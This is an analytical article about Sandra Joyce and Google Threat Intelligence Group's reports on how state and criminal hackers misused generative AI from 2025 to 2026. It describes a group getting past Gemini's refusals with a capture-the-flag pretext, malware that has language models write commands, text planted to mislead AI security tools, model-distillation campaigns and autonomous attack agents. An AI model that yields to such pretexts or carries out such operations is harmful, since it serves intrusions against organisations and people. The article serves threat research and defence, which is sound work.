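# Sandra Joyce on how threat actors misuse generative AI

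## Who is Sandra Joyce, and what did her group first find?

Sandra Joyce is the vice president who leads Google Threat Intelligence, the part of Google that tracks threat actors, meaning people or groups that carry out hacking, fraud or hidden influence for a state or for money. Since January 2025, her analysts have published a series of reports on how threat actors use generative AI, software that writes text and code on request. Much of their early evidence came from Gemini, Google's family of AI models and the assistant built on them. They first found that AI made familiar attacks quicker but did not produce new ones. By November 2026, they judged in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) that attacks in which an AI system itself chooses and carries out steps had crossed a significant threshold.

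### Career

From 2003 to 2015 Joyce worked in intelligence and mission support at Battelle Memorial Institute, an American research contractor, where she dealt directly with government agencies, according to Crane NXT's *Sandra Joyce*, a profile from a company on whose board she sits. In 2015 she moved to FireEye, a security company that investigates break-ins for its customers and later took the name Mandiant. ISSA, an association of security professionals, listed her there as senior vice president for global intelligence. By 2020 she was executive vice president and head of Mandiant Threat Intelligence, her title in ChIPs' *Sandra Joyce*, a conference biography. She also oversaw government relations and public policy at Mandiant, according to Aspen Digital. Joyce joined Google when it bought Mandiant in 2022. By May 2024 she held her present title, which appears on Potti and Joyce's *Introducing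 Google Threat Intelligence* (2024), the announcement of a commercial product with the same name as her organisation.

Alongside these jobs she served in the US Air Force Reserve, holding the rank of lieutenant colonel. She has since retired from it, according to RSA Conference's 2026 speaker profile, *Sandra Joyce*. She teaches at the National Intelligence University and is working on a doctorate at Johns Hopkins. National Security Institute's *Sandra Joyce* lists her five master's degrees, including an MBA from MIT, one in cyber policy and one in science and technology intelligence.

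### The group and its method

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which published the findings, combines two teams that watched the same attackers from different places. Mandiant's intelligence staff learned about them largely by helping organisations that hackers had already broken into. The Threat Analysis Group, Google's in-house team, looked for attackers on Google's own services. Each team had its own labels for the groups it followed, and both sets stayed in use until July 2026, when GTIG began to introduce a single scheme in its *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026). IT Brief New Zealand reported that Iranian groups, for instance, now get names that include the word ION. The 2025 findings use older labels such as APT42, in which APT stands for advanced persistent threat, GTIG's term for government-backed hacking, whether the aim is to spy or to destroy.

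On January 29, 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group released *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* to address what it described as a gap in the evidence. Researchers had shown in theory what a hacker might do with a chatbot, but few people outside the AI companies could see what hackers did with one.

GTIG's analysts wanted to learn how hackers used AI in their operations, and whether any of that use amounted to a new kind of attack. GTIG already tracked government-backed groups through what it calls technical signals, traces that tie a group to the computers and services it uses. The analysts compared those signals with activity on the Gemini web application to identify use by groups they knew. They then examined the prompts those groups had typed, partly by reading them and partly with a language model. GTIG did not publish the signals, which is understandable, since an attacker who knew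 them could avoid them. TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* reports, citing a Google spokesperson, that the work took place over the course of 2024.

Starting from known groups helps because most of their prompts would look innocent coming from anyone else. GTIG compared the Chinese groups' questions to those of an IT administrator trying to save time. One group wanted help with Impacket, a toolkit for working with network protocols that many people use legitimately, and the analysts knew the purpose was malicious only because they knew which group was asking. Occasionally they could tie a prompt to an operation. One North Korean group's prompts included questions about organisations it had already tried to hack, in campaigns that Google had detected and disrupted.

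### What the hackers asked for

GTIG identified hacking groups from more than 20 countries among Gemini's users and gave details for four of those countries. SC Media's *Google reveals Gemini AI use by more than 40 state-sponsored APTs* added up the groups.

| Country | Groups seen using Gemini | Typical requests |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | More than 10 | Research on defence organisations and experts, publicly known software flaws, text for phishing |
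| China | More than 20 | Research on targets, scripts, ways to get deeper into a network after a break-in |
| North Korea | Nine | Research on targets and free web hosting, malware development, evading detection |
| Russia | Three | Rewriting public malware in another programming language, adding encryption to code |

Iranian groups were the heaviest users, although China had about twice as many groups on the list. APT42 alone accounted for over 30% of the Iranian hacking groups' use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Abuse Gemini AI Tool* describes APT42 as a group that targets military and political figures in the United States and elsewhere. APT42 looked up individual policy and defence experts and used Gemini to write and polish material for phishing, messages meant to trick a recipient into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. It asked for a list of the critical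 software vulnerabilities of 2023. It also wanted help with training material on how offensive security teams can use AI, so GTIG thought the group was studying the technology as a weapon in its own right.

Across all countries, the most common requests were for help finding errors in code, writing small tools, and converting programs from one programming language to another. Hackers also asked about publicly reported vulnerabilities, requested translations and explanations of technical concepts, gathered information on likely targets, and sought advice on what to do once inside a network. GTIG sorted these requests by stage of the attack lifecycle, which runs from researching a target to stealing data or causing damage, and found some at every stage.

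The requests about working inside a network are the most telling, because the hacker already has a victim or is preparing for one. A Chinese group asked how to silently install an Outlook plug-in on every computer in an organisation, and how to find the network addresses of its administrators. A North Korean group asked for code to detect whether a program was running on a virtual machine, a kind of sealed-off computer that analysts use to examine malware, and received short snippets that performed simple checks. All of this is common knowledge in the field, and a competent programmer could have found it with a search engine and some patience.

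A few actors tried to get past Gemini's safeguards, mostly with prompts copied from public sources, and GTIG judged those attempts unsuccessful. The study also examined covert influence campaigns and North Koreans seeking jobs at Western companies under false identities.

### Productivity without novelty

GTIG concluded that threat actors were getting productivity gains from AI, which made known kinds of attack quicker or easier. It found that they had not yet developed novel capabilities, meaning things they could not do, or could not feasibly do, before. The analysts wrote that AI was "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be".

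They set no formal threshold for novelty, but their statement to TechTarget indicates how they judged it. Hackers had asked about ways to evade detection, move through a network and gain higher access rights, all of which were already published techniques. Those researching vulnerabilities had asked about ones already reported. The working test was therefore whether a technique existed before the hacker asked about it. This is a reasonable way to judge invention but a much weaker way to judge danger, since an old technique can badly damage an organisation that has not prepared for it. Google's advice at the time reflected this, with Venables and Kiel (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, urging organisations to strengthen their defences against known, longstanding tactics while others kept watch on the new ones.

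GTIG compared skilled hackers' use of generative AI to their use of Metasploit and Cobalt Strike. Metasploit is a framework with a large stock of ready-made attack code, and Cobalt Strike is a commercial product for controlling computers after a break-in. Security testers use both to imitate attackers, and attackers use both in real attacks. These tools don't make impossible attacks possible, but they became standard equipment for intruders because they save the work of building everything from scratch. For less skilled hackers, GTIG thought AI was also a learning tool that could help them build tools sooner and adopt techniques that others had worked out. GTIG expected AI to let threat actors "move faster and at higher volume".

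GTIG also distinguished two ways of using a model. A hacker can ask it for help, such as with code or the text of an email, and then carry out the attack themselves. Or the hacker can instruct the model to take the harmful action itself, such as finding sensitive data and sending it out of a network. The overwhelming majority of the activity in 2024 consisted of requests for help. The analysts expected this to change as new models and agentic systems (AI that acts in several steps with little supervision) arrived, but thought current language models, on their own, were unlikely to give threat actors breakthrough capabilities. Lazzaro (2025), in *Google's Gemini is helping hackers work faster but hasn't unlocked new attacks—yet*, also treated the result as provisional and warned against complacency. Looking back on the finding that November, Joyce wrote that hackers had been using Gemini "mostly"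 for productivity gains, which was slightly softer wording than the original.

### The keynote of April 2025

Joyce presented the findings at the RSA Conference, a large annual security industry gathering in San Francisco. Her keynote was scheduled for April 29 (Google Cloud, 2025). In their abstract, the organisers declared that the time for speculation, hype and guesswork was over (RSA Conference, *RSAC™ 2025 Conference Keynote*, 2025).

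The next day she published a written version in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (Joyce, 2025), which opens with a complaint about how her own industry talks about AI. She wrote that people often speculated about what AI would do one day and neglected what it was doing now, while security teams were still trying out AI products without knowing how these would fit into their work. She also argued that anecdotes about single incidents gave a distorted picture, and that an industry that relied on them might "lurch from one headline to the next".

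She contrasted this with the Gemini data. Hackers were making existing phases of an attack more efficient, and she had seen no fundamentally new attacks driven by AI. They used Gemini much as other people use AI at work, to brainstorm and refine. She said much of the discussion could feel "overly alarmist". ITPro's *RSAC Conference day two* gave a similar account of the talk, focusing on Iran, China and North Korea.

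Joyce's summary overstates her group's report in one place. She wrote that the group had not observed prompt attacks, which are attempts to manipulate a model through crafted input. GTIG had reported only that it saw no *original or persistent* attempts. It had recorded several crude ones, which used copied prompts against Gemini's safeguards, and it classed such prompts as a form of prompt attack. The difference does not affect her main conclusion, but someone who read only her summary would have thought that nobody had tried.

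The abstract promised data from Mandiant's investigations of real break-ins as well as from Gemini, but the written version's account of attackers uses only Gemini data. Mandiant's case files would have been a valuable check, because an investigator on a victim's network may find traces of AI whichever company's model the hacker used.

### What the method could not see

The study covered only hackers whom Google had already identified, and only their use of Gemini's web application. It also missed known groups that hid their tracks well enough to avoid being matched. A hacker working on something new has good reason not to type it into a product run by a company that hunts hackers. The sample therefore probably leans towards careless users and routine questions, which would make a finding of "nothing novel" more likely.

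Russian government hackers are among the most capable in the world, but GTIG found three groups that used Gemini only a little, for purposes that mostly appeared harmless. GTIG said it did not know why and offered three possible explanations. The Russians may have stayed off Western platforms to avoid surveillance. They may have used AI tools from Russian companies or run models on their own machines, which would give them full control. Or they may have preferred another Western company's model. A competitor of Google could have seen their activity in that last case, but no AI company could have seen it if they ran their own models. None of the explanations implies that Russian hackers made little use of AI, and the same report gives reasons to doubt that they did. It describes a pro-Russian influence operation that had probably used language models to rewrite news articles in 2024. It also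 describes the North Korean group APT43 visiting several AI tools other than Gemini, for purposes that GTIG could not establish.

Criminals working for money were also largely outside the study. GTIG knew of them mainly through underground forums, where sellers advertised models without safety restrictions under names such as WormGPT and FraudGPT. GTIG based its conclusion about novelty on government-backed groups.

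GTIG reported numbers of groups and shares of use but no totals for prompts or accounts, so a reader cannot tell whether APT42's 30% stands for hundreds of requests or many thousands. In the group counts, a group that asked a few harmless questions counts the same as one that used Gemini every day. GTIG also did not trace how many attacks succeeded with Gemini's help or measure how much time the help saved. The productivity gain is an inference from the kinds of things hackers asked for, though a plausible one, given how many programmers find the same help useful.

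Google was also judging its own product. The January findings are too weak to support Venables and Kiel's claim that Gemini's built-in safeguards prevented more disruptive use. GTIG itself described the attempts to defeat the safeguards as low-effort, so this was not much of a test. The data don't distinguish between three possible explanations for why hackers achieved nothing novel: the safeguards held, the models of 2024 were not good enough, or the hackers didn't need anything novel.

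GTIG wrote in the report that Gemini produced no malware or other content "that could plausibly be used in a successful malicious campaign". This sentence appears in a passage about attempts to abuse Google's own products, such as Gmail and Chrome, and it makes more sense if it applies only to those attempts. It would be hard to believe as a claim about the whole study, because a few pages later GTIG describes APT42 using Gemini to craft phishing material.

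Google also had a political interest in the subject. It released the study with recommendations for policymakers and an essay by Kent Walker, its president of global affairs. Google's *AI and security* (2025) framed the package around keeping America's lead in AI. Walker argued that defenders were "still ahead -- for now", as TechTarget reported, and asked for government policies to help American companies stay ahead. A finding that hackers had gained little from an American model suited that argument. But Google also sells security services, and a company in that business rarely loses customers by warning of threats. Google therefore had commercial incentives both to understate the threat and to overstate it, and they are not a good reason to dismiss the findings.

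A better reason to take the findings seriously is that others saw much the same. GTIG said its results were consistent with those of its industry peers, and SC Media pointed to a 2024 report in which Microsoft and OpenAI had described Iranian, Chinese, North Korean and Russian use of AI. This makes it less likely that hackers were doing something very different on a rival's chatbot, though an AI company that looks for known hackers among its own users can miss the same activity as Google. Security firms without a chatbot to defend are more useful sources. Sergey Shykevich of Check Point told TechTarget that his company also saw threat actors using AI mainly to streamline daily work, and had still not seen this lead to sophisticated or previously unseen malware.

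Alex Delamotte of SentinelLabs, the research arm of the security firm SentinelOne, agreed with the findings but doubted that refusals were the right thing to focus on. She pointed out that hackers were readily getting code that is not malicious in itself, such as the script for reading Windows event logs that a Chinese group had requested. Professional security testers have long saved development time by borrowing open-source code, and she thought hackers could now save time in the same way without asking Gemini for anything it would refuse.

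## What changed the assessment after 2025 began?

The January 2025 assessment that attackers had gained productivity from AI but nothing novel stood for about ten months. On November 5, 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group launched a new series, the AI Threat Tracker, and reported that attackers were now deploying "novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". By November 2026 it had published four more reports. These drew on broader evidence than the Gemini prompts used in the first study, including, by May 2026, Mandiant's investigations of break-ins.

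### Malware that queries a language model

The main case in November 2025 was PROMPTSTEAL, a program that collected documents for APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government. GTIG found APT28 using it against Ukraine in June 2025, and Ukraine's computer emergency team reported the same program as LAMEHUG. It looked like an image generator. While the user typed requests for pictures, the program sent other requests through the AI-hosting platform Hugging Face to Qwen2.5-Coder, a Chinese language model for writing code. These requests were for commands that would gather details of the computer and copy documents from the user's folders. The program ran the model's output without checking it and sent the results to the attackers.

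Ordinary malware carries its commands inside it, so analysts who catch one copy can read them, and security software can look for the same commands on other machines. PROMPTSTEAL carried a plain-English description of what the commands should achieve, and an AI model wrote them while the program ran, so they could differ from one victim to the next. But the program needs a connection to somebody else's AI service and a key to use it, which the service's operator can cancel. (GTIG thought APT28's keys were probably stolen.) The model may also return a command that doesn't work, and a competent programmer could have written fixed commands for the same job. The malware's way of getting its commands was new, but older spyware also copied documents and sent them to the attacker.

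GTIG called this its first sighting of malware querying a language model in a live operation. It gave no number of victims. It listed PROMPTSTEAL with four other programs that it considered novel:

| Malware | Role of AI | Status in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | A model writes commands for collecting files | Seen in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | AI tools already on the victim's computer search for passwords and keys | Seen in operations |
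| FRUITSHELL | Text inside the program is meant to mislead AI-based security software | Seen in operations |
| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini rewrites the program to help it avoid detection | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | A model writes parts of a ransomware attack as it runs | Experimental |

FRUITSHELL does not query a model itself, so only two of the programs that attackers had used in operations relied on a model while running. PROMPTFLUX attracted attention because it queried Gemini, but its developer had disabled the self-rewriting function in some copies, and GTIG said the malware could not yet break into a device or network.

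Joyce was more cautious than her group in the column she published the same day. The report said attackers were "deploying" the new malware, but she wrote that they were "experimenting with deploying" it. Google's summary also described experimenting. Her wording fits the table better, although her next sentence described a shift "from experimentation to wider takeup of tools", which suggests the opposite. The report's opening claim was bolder than its evidence, but GTIG largely conceded in the report that the samples were immature. It called the technique "still nascent", said it was only starting to see such activity, and labelled two of its five examples experimental.

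The November findings also weakened some of the earlier reassurance about Gemini's safeguards. A Chinese group asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system it had already broken into, and Gemini refused. When the group said it was playing capture-the-flag, a hacking competition held for practice, Gemini gave it information that could help it exploit the system. According to Joyce, the group kept using this pretext for several weeks. Google disabled the group's accounts and adjusted the model. Relying on Gemini was also risky for hackers. An Iranian group, TEMP.Zagros, asked for help with a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key, and GTIG used what it learned to disrupt the campaign.

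### HONESTCUE and the copying of models

The next report, published on February 12, 2026, was less alarming. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) wrote that it had not yet seen government-backed hackers achieve "breakthrough capabilities". The main new malware it described was HONESTCUE, which first appeared in September 2025. HONESTCUE prompts Gemini to write a short program that downloads and starts another piece of malware, then runs that program in memory, where it leaves fewer traces. The prompt looks harmless on its own, so a safeguard that checks each prompt separately is unlikely to block it. GTIG thought the author was one person or a small group with limited skills, still at the proof-of-concept stage. It could not connect the samples to any group it tracked and reported no victims.

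The report gave more prominence to attempts to copy Gemini. In a distillation attack, someone sends a model many questions and uses the answers to train a rival model. One campaign sent more than 100,000 prompts, apparently to reproduce Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google's systems recognised the campaign in real time and, GTIG said, protected the reasoning it targeted. The report attributed the copying attempts to private companies and researchers around the world. GTIG had not seen government-backed groups attack the models directly, and it said that copying posed little risk to ordinary users. The problem is mostly commercial theft, though someone who wants a model without safeguards could later use a copy.

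Ilia Kolochenko, chief executive of the security company ImmuniWeb, dismissed the whole report as "poorly orchestrated PR of Google's AI technology", according to Riley (2026), in *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks*. Google did have AI products to sell, but GTIG had described HONESTCUE as a prototype and denied that there had been a breakthrough, which suggests it was not exaggerating. GTIG also contradicted the sellers of Xanthorox, who presented it as a custom-built AI for hackers, by reporting that it ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini.

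### Joyce's forecast and Anthropic's evidence

Joyce gave her view of where this was heading in an interview for *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026), published on April 28. She grouped attackers' use of AI under scale, speed and sophistication. Her clearest example concerned speed. Intruders used to stop for days or weeks to research their next step or find someone who could help, but some now asked an AI system during the break-in. Attackers were also trying out tools such as HexStrike MCP, which combines many AI-enabled functions and was made for red teams, the specialists who imitate attackers to test an organisation's defences.

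Mitchell reports that fully agentic attacks on a mass scale had not yet been widely observed. Joyce said, "I think we're going to see it very, very soon." The article does not include the question she was answering, but the quotation appears under a heading about agentic attacks, so she was probably referring to them.

Anthropic, a rival company that makes the Claude models, had already reported a similar case in November 2025, an espionage campaign described in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). The attackers connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to freely available security testing tools. The AI ran the tools, interpreted the results and decided what to do next, from scouting targets to moving through networks and taking data. The attackers broke into government and critical infrastructure organisations in several countries.

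In that same month, GTIG's leading example was a program that queried a model for commands to copy files. As late as February 2026, GTIG wrote that it had found a tool advertised as creating autonomous agents, but no evidence that such capabilities were being used in the wild. Joyce's April statement is compatible with Anthropic's case, because a single campaign doesn't show that a practice is widespread. Still, the gap between the two companies' reports illustrates how much a company can miss when attackers use another company's model.

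Guru and colleagues also studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each actor from 0 to 100 by adding up the threat the actor posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm. The share of actors at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers said better detection may have contributed to this rise. They picked accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the sample may not represent all hackers who use Claude. Because the score measures how concerning a case is, the rise does not show that more attacks succeeded.

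Most of these hackers still used AI for preparation. About 69% of them used it to develop tools, mainly malware, while only 54 of the 832 used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Those 54 had higher risk scores on average. The espionage campaign scored the maximum of 100 although it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors. It stood out because its operators had built software around the model that let the AI link one step to the next without waiting for instructions.

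### The zero-day of May 2026

On May 11, 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers exploit before its maker has a fix, and finding one normally takes skill and time. Several criminals were planning mass attacks together. Their script bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password, in a popular open-source system administration tool, though the attacker still needed a valid password.

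GTIG did not believe the criminals had used Gemini, so it had no prompts to read and worked from the script itself. The code had many explanatory notes, like those in a tutorial, and was laid out like a textbook example. It also included an invented severity score for the flaw, which is a typical AI fabrication. GTIG therefore concluded with "high confidence" that an AI model had helped discover the flaw and turn it into a working attack.

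The stylistic evidence better supports the second half of that conclusion. A person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the script, and the script would look much the same. GTIG's case that AI helped find the flaw depends more on the kind of flaw. The developers had built in an exception that contradicted their own security check. Conventional scanning tools mostly look for crashes and mishandled input, and would not flag code that runs as written. A language model can compare what the code does with what the developers seem to have intended, so it may detect the contradiction. That makes AI discovery plausible, but human researchers find such mistakes too.

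GTIG told the software's maker about the flaw and worked with it to disrupt the operation, but said only that its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use. It did not explain this caution, but there are good grounds for it, because nobody can observe the attacks that would otherwise have happened, and a few uses of the exploit might have gone unnoticed. Fortune was less careful. Its headline for O'Brien (2026), *‘It’s here’: Google issues dire warning after catching hackers using AI*, went on to say that the hackers had used AI "to break into computers", although GTIG had described a planned campaign and no victims.

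The same report contained early signs of the agentic attacks Joyce had predicted. A group with suspected links to China used HexStrike and another AI testing framework, Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and a large East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents chose between scanning tools and checked possible weaknesses with little supervision, though GTIG did not say that the attackers gained access. PROMPTSPY, Android malware which the security company ESET had discovered, sent Gemini a description of the screen and received instructions on where to tap or swipe. Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its Play store. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test attack code for them. GTIG thought this volume of work would be impractical without AI.

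Chinese groups had also started using software that pools many AI accounts or automates the registration of new ones. This makes it harder to recognise known groups among Gemini's users, which the January 2025 study had depended on.

### Six hours

The report of September 8, 2026, included a successful attack in which AI agents did much of the work. A financially motivated attacker broke into an organisation's cloud account in the second quarter of that year. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, the attacker then took less than six hours to plan, build and launch a campaign from that account to collect other organisations' login details, using a coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of written instructions for AI agents.

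The agents managed the scanning for weak systems, fixed errors as they arose and changed the internet addresses the traffic came from. They stole thousands of passwords, keys and other credentials. CyberInsider reports that GTIG saw no new hacking technique in the operation, but found it significant because the agents had combined old ones so quickly and independently. GTIG also found an exposed server running a platform called Recon, which had sorted and checked more than 23,800 stolen secrets. A Chinese espionage group tried to create an agent that could study a target and decide what to do, but never finished building it.

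In January 2025, GTIG could only suspect that some hackers ran their own models. ITPro reports that GTIG later had a case in which a Chinese group that attacked American medical facilities ran its own model on cloud computers it had broken into. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, said it was now safe to assume that all threat actors used AI in some capacity. GTIG has not published a count that would test this assumption.

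GTIG still did not report autonomous hacking. It considered the shift incremental, according to SecurityBrief Asia, and CyberInsider reported that GTIG had seen no system discover and exploit zero-days against real targets entirely on its own.

### Exploit_agent and Stage 5

Ten weeks later, on November 16, Google published *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026). The main evidence for this claim was a system that GTIG named exploit_agent, which its analysts had found on a server that the operator had left exposed. Riley (2026) explains how it worked in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*. Several language models, some from leading AI companies and some running locally, compared the code of popular web applications before and after each security update, which can reveal the flaw that the update fixed. The system then wrote an attack that would work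 against anyone who had not yet installed the update, and launched it automatically.

Comments in the code were in Russian, and Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, notes that GTIG's case for Russian-speaking operators rests on them. GTIG did not name a group or a state. Data on the server suggested that the main targets were French media, entertainment and education websites. The server also held data stolen from victims, so the operation had succeeded at least some of the time. But Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, points out that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had breached. Some AI-written exploits failed, and the tools left conspicuous traces, which for now makes them easier to detect.

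In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), Kelli Vanderlee, a GTIG analyst and one of the report's four authors, contrasted this case with the zero-day in May, when AI had helped people find a flaw and write an exploit. She said this was the first case GTIG had identified in which language models automated finding the flaw, writing the exploit and breaking in.

It is unclear whether this reversed GTIG's September finding, because accounts of that finding differ. Riley recalls GTIG saying it had seen no fully autonomous attack systems used against real targets, which would make November a clear change. CyberInsider reports that the September statement was about zero-days. That narrower statement could still be true, because Exploit_agent worked from published updates and so attacked flaws that already had fixes.

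GTIG also placed the threat at Stage 5 on its own scale. *Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’* (Mancini, 2026), an article for The Hill, defines Stage 5 as AI models carrying out multiple stages of the attack lifecycle with at least one human operator involved. Mancini does not define the other stages, so readers can infer little from the number about how much further the threat could progress. The definition seems to conflict with Google's statement, which described AI systems scanning updates, working out the flaw and building an attack "all without human involvement".

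The two descriptions probably cover different things. Google's phrase applies to the cycle from software update to attack, which ran without anyone approving each step. The definition's mention of an operator applies to the whole operation. Somebody had to install exploit_agent, connect it to its models and use the stolen data, and one of the Russian comments included instructions on where to enter the access keys. The server also held scripts for exploring a victim's network and guessing passwords, but the published accounts do not establish that AI ran these unaided. Otto's claim that no human was in the loop at any stage of the intrusion therefore goes beyond the evidence. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, was more careful in Information Age, saying that the system went from a published fix to an attempted break-in "without a person steering each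 step".

Other attackers automated less. One used CAIRN, an open-source framework that runs several AI agents, during an intrusion in the American aerospace sector. Another used a customised version of a similar framework, PentAGI, to look for weaknesses in organisations across Asia between late August and early October. The widest campaign involved PaperCut, a maker of print management software. Riley reports that it began four days after two flaws in PaperCut's servers were disclosed and hit hundreds of organisations, and that the security company GreyNoise believes the attackers used language models to build their exploits. In one case they gained administrator control of a victim's network within minutes.

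Joyce's prediction of "very, very soon" held up well less than seven months later, though no single case quite matches the attack she had in mind. Exploit_agent was agentic, but its number of victims is unknown. Accounts of the PaperCut campaign, which was large enough, show that AI helped prepare and run the attack but don't establish that it acted alone.

In Matthews's report, Hultquist says that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale". Security researchers and hackers have long compared software before and after an update, so exploit_agent would hardly count as novel by GTIG's working test of January 2025. But GTIG had come to give more weight to how many steps the AI carried out by itself and how little time that left the victim to respond.

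## How does AI help attackers deceive people?

Attackers use AI to write fluently in foreign languages, research the people they want to fool, and create fake faces and voices. GTIG has good evidence that they do this, but very little evidence that AI makes the deception work better. In the one case where it reported how an audience responded, a pro-China propaganda network used AI-generated news presenters but did not get significantly more engagement from real viewers.

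Most of these findings come from Joyce's group, not Joyce herself. In *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (2026), her written statement to a House subcommittee on June 4, she focused on software flaws, AI agents and attacks on the software that surrounds AI models. She did not mention fake workers, influence campaigns or deepfakes, which are realistic images, video or audio faked with AI.

### North Korean IT workers

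North Korea places IT workers in remote freelance and full-time jobs at foreign companies. The workers apply under false identities, conceal their locations and send their wages back to the regime. In January 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that the scheme involved thousands of workers and had affected hundreds of US-based companies.

A fake worker has to deceive people for longer than the sender of a phishing email does, first in an application and an interview, and then with colleagues for as long as the job lasts. The evidence from Gemini concerns the application. One North Korean government-backed group used Gemini to draft cover letters and work proposals, and asked about average salaries for particular jobs and about jobs on LinkedIn. North Korean users also asked about the best servers for freelancers on Discord, a chat platform.

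GTIG acknowledged that any job seeker might ask such things. It said only that a connection with the scheme was likely, because it had already linked the users to a North Korean group and North Korea was known for placing workers this way. GTIG's reading fits the questions better than the alternative, that the users planned to pose as recruiters, as North Korean hackers also do. A fake recruiter would need to know job titles and salaries but would have no use for a cover letter.

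GTIG also found possible signs of AI use outside Gemini. Some of the workers had accounts with Monica and Ahrefs, two services that offer help with writing, which could make up for weak English. One suspected worker's profile photo closely resembled several different pictures on the internet, so GTIG suspected that someone had made it with an image manipulation tool. That tool may not have used generative AI, since people combined photographs long before it existed. The workers also had accounts with Data Annotation Tech, a company that hires people to train AI models. GTIG did not say what they did there, and the work may have been just another source of wages.

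In the same report, GTIG described no use of AI during job interviews, although a false face or halting English would be hardest to hide there. Some of the AI tools that APT43 visited create realistic portraits, but the group might have wanted the faces for its own phishing.

In April 2025 GTIG reported on the workers' activity in Europe and described one worker who used at least 12 personas. Each persona needs its own work history, photograph and writing style, and a language model makes most of these easy to produce. The number of personas is not itself evidence of AI, however, because a patient person could create as many with a few templates.

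The scheme works, since companies have hired these people. But GTIG has not compared workers who used AI with workers who did not, and its count of affected companies covers the whole scheme. It also did not report that anyone sent the cover letters written with Gemini or got a job with one. A worker who programs well may get hired easily even with a mediocre letter. AI probably helps more after the hiring, when the worker has to write to colleagues every day in a foreign language, but the prompts GTIG described don't cover that stage. GTIG's May 2026 report on AI misuse does not discuss the workers.

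### Tailored phishing

People have long looked for bad grammar and awkward phrasing to spot phishing messages. In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group warned that language models could remove most of these signs, because an attacker who barely speaks the target's language can now produce text in the tone of a particular profession or organisation.

The Iranian group APT42 began using Gemini to help decide who the sender of a message should pretend to be, as well as how the message should read. In the January 2025 data, it asked Gemini for translations into "fluent English" and tailored its material to an American defence organisation. A year later, GTIG described a more deliberate procedure, in which APT42 looked up official email addresses and researched a target's possible business partners to find a believable reason for making contact. It then gave Gemini the target's biography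 and asked for a persona or situation likely to get a reply.

UNC2970, a North Korean group, impersonates corporate recruiters and focuses on the defence sector. It used Gemini to gather public information about valuable targets, including which technical jobs major defence and cybersecurity companies had and what those jobs paid. Someone who receives an unexpected job offer will probably check first whether the role and salary make sense. GTIG noted that such research is hard to distinguish from ordinary professional research.

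That difficulty limits what a model's safeguards can do. Salespeople look up business contacts and job hunters look up salaries, so a model that refused such requests would be much less useful to legitimate users. Google disabled the accounts and other assets connected with APT42 and UNC2970.

GTIG also wrote about "rapport-building phishing", in which a model keeps up a believable conversation over several messages before the attacker sends anything harmful. This would be a larger change than better grammar, because a person can hold only so many conversations at once. GTIG's two examples, APT42 and UNC2970, involved research, invented personas and translation, but GTIG did not describe a model conversing with a victim in either case.

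GTIG's best evidence that attackers used AI-assisted research in real phishing came from UNC6418, a group it could not attribute to any country. The group used Gemini to look for sensitive account credentials and email addresses. Shortly afterwards, GTIG saw it target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign aimed at Ukraine and the defence sector. The evidence was weaker for Temp.HEX, a Chinese group that had used Gemini and other AI tools to compile information on people in Pakistan. GTIG did not see it attack those people, but the group soon added similar targets in Pakistan to its campaign.

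Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that by May 2026 attackers were asking AI models for the internal hierarchies of large companies, especially their finance, security and human resources departments, and for the names of outside firms the companies worked with. One attacker tried to identify the make and model of a prominent target's computer, and asked for photographs of the person using it. An attacker with such details can write to the few employees who have access to money or sensitive data, instead of sending the same message to everyone.

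None of these reports includes the number of people who opened a message, replied or gave up a password. GTIG's statement that AI can improve phishing is therefore an expectation, although a sensible one. UNC6418 at least tried to get messages to its targets, but GTIG did not say whether anyone fell for them. To show that AI helped, GTIG would also need to know how many people would have fallen for messages written without it.

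Joyce told Congress that exploits were the most common way into a network in the intrusions her group observed. So even in mid-2026, tricking an employee was not the leading method. Attackers may still have become better at phishing while improving faster at finding flaws.

### Voice and video fraud

In a business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or a supplier and persuades an employee to transfer money. Careful employees used to check such requests by phoning the supposed sender. A cloned voice or a faked video call makes that check less reliable.

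In January 2025 GTIG wrote that it had seen evidence of criminals using manipulated voice and video in these frauds. It gave no cases, amounts or success rate. It also mentioned media reports that criminals had used the unrestricted model WormGPT to write more persuasive payment requests.

The blog post *as smart machine wars begin to ramp up* (2025), about a talk Joyce gave at the Cipher Brief Threat Conference in Georgia, describes a much more concrete case, in which a deepfake deceived a finance officer into paying out $25 million. The example may be the blogger's rather than Joyce's, and a personal blog is a weak source either way. If the account is right, the fake itself deceived the victim, which GTIG has not established for any phishing message it has described. One large loss can't show how often such frauds succeed, because failed attempts attract little attention.

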